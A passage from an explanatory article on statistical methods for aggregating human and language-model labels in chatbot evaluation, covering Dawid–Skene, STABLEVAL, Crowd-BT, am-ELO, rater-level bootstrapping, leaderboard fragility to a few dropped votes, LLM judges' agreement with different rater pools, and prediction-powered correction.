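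Evaluators can guard against this by including some replies that they have checked themselves and keeping the labels of those replies fixed throughout the calculation. If the checked replies include false dates, the four careless raters no longer appear perfectly accurate. Evaluators can't check questions of taste this way, and the assumption of one true label may be wrong for them.

### Keeping the probabilities

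Analysts often finish a Dawid–Skene calculation by giving each item its most probable label, so a reply with a 0.8 probability of being bad is labelled "bad". *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) skips this step and uses the probabilities directly. If a good reply earns 1 point and a bad one 0, the reply in the worked example earns 0.2. Majority vote would give it 1, and standard Dawid–Skene would give it 0. A chatbot's score is the average over its replies.

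Scoring replies with probabilities instead of majority votes is meant to make rankings depend less on who rated the replies. When a reply's majority rests on one vote, removing one rater can change its score from 1 to 0, while a probability usually changes less. To test this, Bonagiri and colleagues repeatedly dropped random raters and measured how much each system's rank varied. The last three columns show the standard deviation of the ranks, so lower values mean steadier rankings.

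| Dataset | Labels | Unanimous items | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot replies) | 6,710 | 16.6% | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in chatbot conversations) | 9,571 | 78.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (factual summaries) | 2,859 | 65.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 78 | 69.2% | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

STABLEVAL gave the most stable ranking on MT-Bench, where 65 raters had compared replies from six chatbots. But with all the raters included, it ranked the chatbots in the same order as majority vote did. On ConvAbuse and QAGS, the choice of method made no difference, but each dataset compares only two systems, so the rankings could change little. STABLEVAL did slightly worse on MSLR, which had only two raters, too few to learn much about either.

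The original MT-Bench raters chose between two replies, and Bonagiri and colleagues converted each choice into separate labels, marking a winner "correct", a loser "incorrect" and tied replies "partial". A reply that beat a weak rival and lost to a strong one therefore has conflicting labels even if every rater agreed about both comparisons. The 16.6% figure probably makes the raters look more divided than they were, and some of what the method treats as a rater's unreliability may come from which pairs of replies that rater saw.

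A stable ranking can still be wrong, so the researchers also ran simulations in which they knew the true scores. With five labels per item, STABLEVAL's squared error was 2.36 thousandths, compared with 2.62 for majority vote and 1.56 for standard Dawid–Skene. With three labels per item, STABLEVAL had the largest error, at 5.71, compared with 4.78 for majority vote and 3.59 for Dawid–Skene. One likely reason is that STABLEVAL assumes the same starting odds for every chatbot, which pulls the best chatbots' scores down towards the average and the worst ones' up when labels are few. When 40% of the simulated raters were hostile, majority vote had the largest error, at 8.42, compared with 5.54 for STABLEVAL.

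These results support using STABLEVAL when an evaluation has many labels per item and raters of very uneven quality. Many chatbot evaluations collect only three labels per item, and in simulations of that case standard Dawid–Skene was more accurate and about equally stable. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that both methods assume raters are independent, and that modelling raters this way can hide real minority views.

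### Weighting voters in pairwise rankings

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model also treats all voters alike. Crowd-BT, from 2013, adds one number per rater, η, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes as the chance that the rater agrees with the true preference:

P(rater picks A) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

A rater with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, one with η = 0.5 votes at random, and one with η = 0 follows the model with the preferences reversed. Fitting the model estimates each rater's η and the chatbots' scores together, so votes from near-random raters hardly affect the scores. Estimates of η are unstable for raters with few votes. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) stabilizes them by adding an imaginary rater to the data, and *Efficient Bayesian Inference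 from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses a Bayesian version of a model that includes rater quality.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, put the rater's number in a different place:

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ(a − b))

Here a and b are the chatbots' strengths and θ is the rater's ability to tell them apart. At θ = 0 the rater is guessing, and a negative θ means that the rater tends to prefer the weaker chatbot. (A traditional Elo rating changes after every vote and so depends on the order of the votes. Despite its name, am-ELO fits all the votes at once.)

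Crowd-BT suits raters who sometimes click without reading, while am-ELO suits raters who read but miss small differences. For example, suppose chatbot A is so much stronger than chatbot B that an ordinary voter would pick it 98% of the time. A Crowd-BT rater with η = 0.8 would pick it 79% of the time, and never more than 80%, however wide the gap. An am-ELO rater with half the usual ability would pick it 88% of the time, rising towards 100% as the gap widened.

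Liu and colleagues tested am-ELO on Chatbot Arena votes from April to June 2023. They kept only raters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people out of about 13,000 network addresses and 4,321 of 33,000 votes. On votes not used to fit the model, modelling the raters raised the chance of scoring a win above a loss from 75.0% to 75.8%. This small gain was measured only on the platform's most active users, so the test doesn't show whether the method helps with the many visitors who vote once or twice.

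The researchers also corrupted some raters' votes to test whether am-ELO could detect those raters. It gave nearly all of them an ability below zero. But the "random" corruption changed every win it was applied to, half the time to a tie and half the time to a loss. Someone who really votes at random agrees with the ranking about as often as they disagree with it, so their ability would be near zero, and an honest rater with few votes might have a similar ability. Careless raters should therefore be harder to detect in practice than this simulation suggests.

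In both models, reliability means agreement with everyone else's ranking, so a sincere rater with unusual tastes loses influence. Neither model can be used to check whether the crowd is right, because reversing the whole ranking and making every ability negative fits the votes equally well. When Liu and colleagues ran their method five times without a rule to prevent this, three of the rankings came out in the opposite order to the other two. Their rule makes the abilities add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most raters vote responsibly.

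Outsiders can't always apply these models to open platforms. The Arena data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) doesn't identify voters, so an analyst can't tell whether two votes came from the same person.

### Resampling items and raters

Every score needs a margin of error, which evaluators often estimate by bootstrapping. A computer draws votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, until it has a set of the same size. It recalculates the scores from that set and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of a chatbot's recalculated scores is its 95% confidence interval.

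Resampling individual votes treats them as independent, which is wrong when each person casts many. Suppose ten raters each make 100 comparisons between two evenly matched chatbots, A and B, and the raters' individual rates of preferring A vary with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Resampling the 1,000 votes gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. The true figure is about 3.5 points, because the result depends heavily on which ten people took part. The 1,000 votes contain about as much information as 200 independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) warns that its estimates of the number of votes needed are best cases for this reason.

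The remedy is to resample raters as well as items. The computer draws ten raters with replacement, so one person's labels may all appear twice and another's not at all, and then does the same for items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues applied this to the DICES conversations, where every rater had judged every conversation. In their simulation with 5,000 ratings, the p-value (the chance of seeing a difference this large if the two models were equally good) was 0.019 when they ignored which labels came from the same person and 0.045, just below the usual limit of 0.05, when they took this into account.

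The effect was larger for the toxic comments, which the original researchers had assigned in batches of 20, with the same people labelling every comment in a batch. With the batches taken into account, a significant difference in accuracy required 2,500 ratings instead of 500. Evaluators who give each worker a block of conversations create the same problem.

STABLEVAL's published intervals come from resampling only the items, so they leave out the variation due to which raters took part, although the method is meant to reduce that variation. Even resampling raters wouldn't reveal a bias that they all share.

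### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Another test of a ranking is how few votes someone would have to remove to change it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) developed a fast method for this test in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two chatbots, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to confirm that the order had changed. Because of this last step, the method reports only real reversals, though it may miss an even smaller set of votes that would also change the order.

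| Data | Votes or games | Removals that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human raters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places. Their order depended on two votes, in which the second-placed version lost to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence because the more surprising a result is, the more it affects a score. If a chatbot has a 95% chance of winning, one loss counts against it as much as 19 wins count for it.

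Surprising votes aren't necessarily mistakes. A language model judged the two votes to be atypical of user preferences, but a strong chatbot does sometimes give a worse answer than a weak one. Deleting votes that favour the weaker chatbot would exaggerate the stronger chatbots' leads.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking was less fragile because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench also ranks only six chatbots, so nearly tied scores are less likely than among the 64 in the Chatbot Arena data. First place was also fragile in the basketball data, where game results contain no labelling errors, so a fragile ranking is not necessarily the raters' fault.

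### Narrow intervals and fragile ranks

A ranking can be this fragile even when its confidence intervals are narrow. A confidence interval shows how much a score varies under random sampling of votes, whereas the removal test drops the votes that most affect the ranking, all of which push the result in the same direction. Suppose two chatbots meet 10,000 times and A wins 5,100. Removing 201 of A's wins would put B ahead, but removing 201 votes at random would take away about 103 of A's wins and 98 of B's, leaving A's lead almost unchanged.

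More votes make the contrast sharper, because they allow smaller leads to count as statistically significant:

| Votes | A's share | 95% interval | A's wins to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 51% | 50.02–51.98% | 201 (2.0%) |
| 1,000,000 | 50.1% | 50.002–50.198% | 2,001 (0.2%) |

Both leads are barely significant. The interval in the second row is a tenth as wide as in the first, but the share of votes needed to overturn the result is also a tenth as large.

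The two-vote reversal in Chatbot Arena is less alarming than it sounds, because first place was practically a tie. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. By a rough calculation, that rate implies that the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 was less than a tenth of its standard error. A reader who checked the confidence intervals would already have distrusted the order.

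Ranks that allow for uncertainty took more votes to change, but still only a few. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with Arena's rule, which ranks a chatbot below another only if their intervals don't overlap. Removing 29 of the 57,477 votes brought another chatbot into first place. Any rule with a cut-off has this weakness, because a small change in the data can make two intervals overlap if they were barely apart.

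Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used a stricter test that required the lower chatbot to move far enough ahead that the two intervals no longer overlapped. In nearly the same Chatbot Arena data, swapping the chatbots in 22nd and 23rd place required removing two votes or reversing one. Putting the lower one ahead without overlap required removing 19 votes or reversing 12. Across seven datasets, the stricter test required about 13 times as many changes on average, and some rankings survived every change the researchers allowed.

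The overall ranking was more stable than individual chatbots' places in it. Changing the 30 most influential votes reversed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of chatbots, and changing 30 random votes had almost no effect. Removing a chatbot had a much larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential one, which had taken part in 6.2% of the battles, 28 of the others changed rank, one of them by ten places. The Bradley–Terry model compares chatbots partly through their shared opponents, so removing one can change the scores of chatbots it was never compared with directly.

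It is very unlikely that exactly the most damaging votes would go missing by chance, but someone trying to manipulate a ranking can look for them. In this dataset, adding nine chosen results was enough to change first place. Casting nine such votes on Arena would take many more than nine visits, because visitors can't choose which chatbots appear.

Evaluators can run the removal test before publishing and report the number of votes beside the interval. If that number is very small, they can describe the chatbots as tied or collect more votes on that pair. They can also check the most influential conversations for errors, provided they apply the same standard whether a vote helps or hurts the leader.

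## Language models as a check on human labels

Rereading conversations by hand takes time, so many evaluators have a language model label the items too. They use its labels to find human labels that look wrong, decide which items a person should see, or supply labels that would otherwise need more raters. Raters make some random mistakes because they are tired or rushing to earn more per hour, and a model can help with these because neither affects its labels. But models learn partly from human preferences, so a model and the raters may share a bias that comparing their labels won't reveal.

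### Finding doubtful labels

The simplest method is for a person to recheck every item on which the language model and the rater disagree. Suppose raters have labelled 1,000 replies as good or bad and got 100 wrong, and a model is right 80% of the time whether or not the rater was. The model will disagree with 80 of the wrong labels and 180 of the correct ones. A person who rechecks those 260 replies can find 80 of the 100 errors with about a quarter of the work of rechecking all 1,000. Switching to the model's label on all 260 without rechecking would fix 80 errors but create 180, leaving 200 wrong labels.

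This method catches slips, such as a misclick or a skipped paragraph, because the model is unlikely to make the same slip on the same item. It misses errors that the model shares. If raters and the model both overlook false dates, their labels match and nobody looks again. (Workers who secretly copy a model's answers also escape, for the same reason.)

Rechecking only the disputed items can also bias labels toward the model's choices on matters of taste. Suppose a rater and a model disagree about 100 pairs of replies that have no right answer, and a second person agrees with the model on half of them. If the second person's choice becomes the final label, 50 more labels match the model, although none of the original labels was a mistake. Relabelling a random sample of undisputed items as well would show how often labels change when the rater and the model agree.

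### Choosing which items need a person

Routing means sending some items to people and leaving the rest to a model. If this works, the evaluator can afford several raters for each difficult item, which reduces random error where it is greatest. The model's labels on the remaining items still reflect any biases it has.

Miranda and colleagues collected MultiPref, the dataset with separate labels from crowdworkers and experts, for *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), a project on learning which comparisons to route to people. They assumed that raters within each pool didn't differ, but Jha found that the two experts on an item disagreed about half the time. The label for a routed item therefore depends heavily on which expert receives it.

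A router has to predict which of the model's verdicts are unreliable before anyone has checked them. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) estimate this for panels of language-model judges, without using human labels, in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* Their risk score rises when the panel has no clear favourite, when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' answers predict, and when preferences change with the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions.

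One test of the risk score used Chatbot Arena conversations and a panel of 17 judges. Measured against the dataset's own answers, the panel's majority verdict was wrong on 34.3% of items. It was wrong on 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores, which implies about 49% in the other half, roughly the error rate of a coin toss. A much simpler method, sorting the items by how evenly the judges' votes split, left 25.2% errors in the half where the judges agreed most.

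Sending the risky half to people therefore looks sensible, but one more human label per item may not be enough to explain why the judges and the original vote disagree. Each Arena conversation has only one visitor's vote, so the judges could be wrong, the visitor could be wrong, or people could be divided. Collecting several human labels on a sample of the risky items would show how often each explanation applies.

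Unanimity among judges isn't a safe reason to skip human review. In one of Ba and colleagues' examples, all the judges preferred the first answer, but the recorded choice was the second. The risk score flagged the example because the judges' preferences were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. Order sensitivity wouldn't reveal a mistake that every judge makes in both orders.

*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes an earlier method that passes an item on when a judge isn't confident and aims to guarantee a given rate of agreement with humans. It also warns that judges with different names or prompts may be near copies of one another, in which case an extra judge adds cost but little information.

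### Testing a model against a left-out rater

Before using a model to supply labels, an evaluator needs to know whether it does at least as well as the person it would replace. Raw agreement with the majority can't show this, because individual raters don't always match the majority either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each rater in turn:

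1. At least three raters label a random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the model labels them too.
2. The evaluator leaves out one rater. For each item, the evaluator works out what share of the remaining raters match the model's label, and what share match the left-out rater's.
3. Whichever has the higher share gets credit for the item. If the shares are equal, both get credit.
4. The model beats the left-out rater if its rate of credit is significantly higher than the rater's rate minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of model labels. The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowdworkers and 20 for experts.
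5. The evaluator repeats this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items the model matches the other raters better 20 times, the left-out rater does so 25 times, and they tie 55 times. Ties count for both, so the model's rate is 75% and the rater's is 80%. With the 20-point allowance for experts, the model has to beat 60%. Its margin of 15 points is about 2.2 standard errors, which is enough to pass before the correction. With the 10-point allowance for crowdworkers, it has to beat 70%, and its margin of 5 points is less than one standard error, which is not enough. A model can therefore pass while matching the group slightly less well than the person it replaces, and the result may depend on the allowance.

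Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot conversations, the task closest to chatbot evaluation. MT-Bench had only about two raters per item, so leaving one out usually left only one to compare against. This makes the comparison noisy, so a failure is weaker evidence against the models than it would be with a larger panel.

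Few crowdsourced datasets have the same people labelling every item, and *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for this. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, swaps one for the model's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. It allows disagreement (1 minus alpha) to rise by up to 10%, so alpha may fall from 0.60 to 0.56. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35.3% of the combinations tested, or 47.3% when each used its best prompt.

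The allowance grows as human agreement falls, so a model that answers at random could pass when agreement is very low. Random answers leave real agreement in only one of the three pairs of labels on each item, so alpha drops to about a third of its value. An alpha of 0.20 would fall to about 0.07, below the permitted minimum of 0.12. But an alpha of 0.05 would fall only to about 0.02, above the permitted minimum of −0.045. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. In their data, the chatbot comparisons in MultiPref had an alpha of 0.28, while preferences between AI-generated images, videos or speech clips had 0.12 or less.

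### The case for and against replacing raters

Some of the evidence for replacing human labels with a model's is strong. In 49 of the 71 combinations that passed with the default prompt, swapping in the model's label raised agreement. One dataset, made up of small photographs, had known answers. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Passing can therefore reflect accuracy when there is a right answer, though recognising a photograph is weak evidence of being able to judge a reply.

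*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that matching human labels proves little if those labels are doubtful. Its example is SummEval, a set of rated summaries that researchers often use to validate language models as judges. The SummEval raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later papers had language models score fluency with a different definition, on a different scale or one summary at a time, then treated a correlation with the human scores as support for the models' judgments. Those scores can correlate even if the models and the raters measured different things.

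The replacement tests don't resolve this objection, because a model scores well on them by reproducing the judgments that raters share. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal model under their test always predicts the raters' majority vote. If most raters prefer the longer reply regardless of its content, the ideal model also picks the longer reply. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with people.

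A pass also shows only that the model is about as good as one rater. A majority vote corrects some of the raters' independent mistakes, so a model that only matches one rater is worse than a panel of three. Running the model three times won't make it as good as the panel if it repeats its mistakes.

On subjective tasks, a model that agrees with people more than they agree with one another may be hiding real differences of opinion. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) test whether swapping in a model leaves agreement about the same. Their model passed on film ratings but not on political fact-checks. This test suits an evaluator who wants to preserve the variety of opinion, but one who needs a single dependable label per item may welcome higher agreement.

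### Which people the model agrees with

Developers often justify using a language model as a judge by citing how often it agrees with humans. Jha tested how much this agreement rate depends on which humans are hired. Three open models, two from Qwen and one from Google, each judged 2,500 MultiPref comparisons twice, once with the replies in each order. The agreement columns cover only the items on which a judge chose the same reply both times.

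| Judge | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowdworkers | Gap in points | Choice reversed by swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 | 23.7% |

A developer could correctly report that the first judge agrees with humans 54% or 47% of the time, depending on which raters are used. The expert figure matters more if the chatbot gives specialist advice, and the crowd figure may matter more for everyday chat. Readers can't tell which figure they are looking at unless the developer describes the rater pool.

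The gaps are less certain than they appear in the table. Over all items, including those on which the judges reversed themselves, they shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points. All three still lean towards the crowd, but two are no longer clearly different from zero. Jha first attributed the gaps to noise in the labels. That should have produced larger gaps for steadier judges, but their gaps were smaller, so Jha withdrew the explanation. Another possibility is that the models learned from crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha couldn't test this without access to the training data.

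Position mattered far more than the choice of pool. If a judge reverses its choice on a quarter to nearly half of the items when the order changes, evaluators need to test it on every pair in both orders, and they can count a reversal as a tie. Answer format also mattered. Jha had a judge label 500 items in two formats, a structured record and a single symbol, and changed nothing else. The two labels matched on just 47.2% of the items. Of the 149 choices that switched from one reply to the other, 146 moved in the same direction.

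A model can also agree with a pool of raters overall but disagree with one group within it. On conversations from the DICES safety dataset, four models passed Omar and colleagues' test when the labels came from all the raters. When the researchers ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, three of the four models failed it for Latinx raters.

### Correcting a model's average with human labels

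An evaluator can use a model's labels without trusting them by measuring the model's bias on a random sample that people have also labelled. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, apply a method called prediction-powered inference. Its basic form is:

corrected average = model's average on all items + average (human − model) on the labelled sample

Suppose a model compares chatbots A and B on 10,000 items and prefers A on 62%. Raters label 500 of those items, chosen at random, and prefer A on 55%. The model prefers A on 61% of the same 500. The raters' figure is 6 points lower than the model's, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 items is 62 − 6 = 56%. This is one point above the raters' 55% because the model's labels suggest that the sample was slightly less favourable to A than the full set.

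The model's labels can make the estimate less precise. If the model and the raters disagree on 30% of items, the standard error is about 2.4 points, compared with 2.2 for the 500 human labels alone. Boyeau and colleagues therefore multiply the model's scores by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. With a weight of 0.4, the corrected figure is 55.4% and the standard error is about 2.1 points, as precise as about 580 human labels. If the model is useless, the weight is 0 and the estimate is just the human average.

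Boyeau and colleagues took 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models, hid most of the votes and had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations. They then used the remaining votes to correct for the judge's errors. The combined estimates were as precise as 20% to 25% more human votes would have given, and up to 35% more with other judges.

The formula corrects the model's estimate towards the human labels, so any bias in those labels remains. Suppose A writes longer answers, and people who ignored length would prefer it only 50% of the time. The raters' 55% then includes five points due to length. The correction removes the model's extra preference for A but keeps those five points, and the smaller standard error makes the biased figure look more trustworthy.

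The labelled items also have to be a random sample, which conflicts with routing only the hardest items to people. Suppose the model overstates A's win rate by 20 points on the hardest fifth of items and by 2.5 points on the rest, an average of 6 points. An evaluator who sent only the hardest items to people would subtract 20 points from the model's 62% and report 42%, making B the winner. The evaluator can avoid this error by also sending people a known proportion of the easy items and weighting those items accordingly.

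Each chatbot needs its own correction, because a judge may make more errors on one chatbot's answers than on another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind. Correcting each model with its own labelled answers put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but far too large a lead. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, a problem that no formula can fully correct.

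New chatbots have no human labels at first. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) estimates a language model judge's likely bias on a new chatbot from its bias on older ones that Arena's visitors have already voted on. This gives a quick provisional score, which human votes can later refine. The method assumes that the judge's bias is similar for new and older chatbots, which may not hold for a chatbot that has an unusual style or was trained to score well with such judges.
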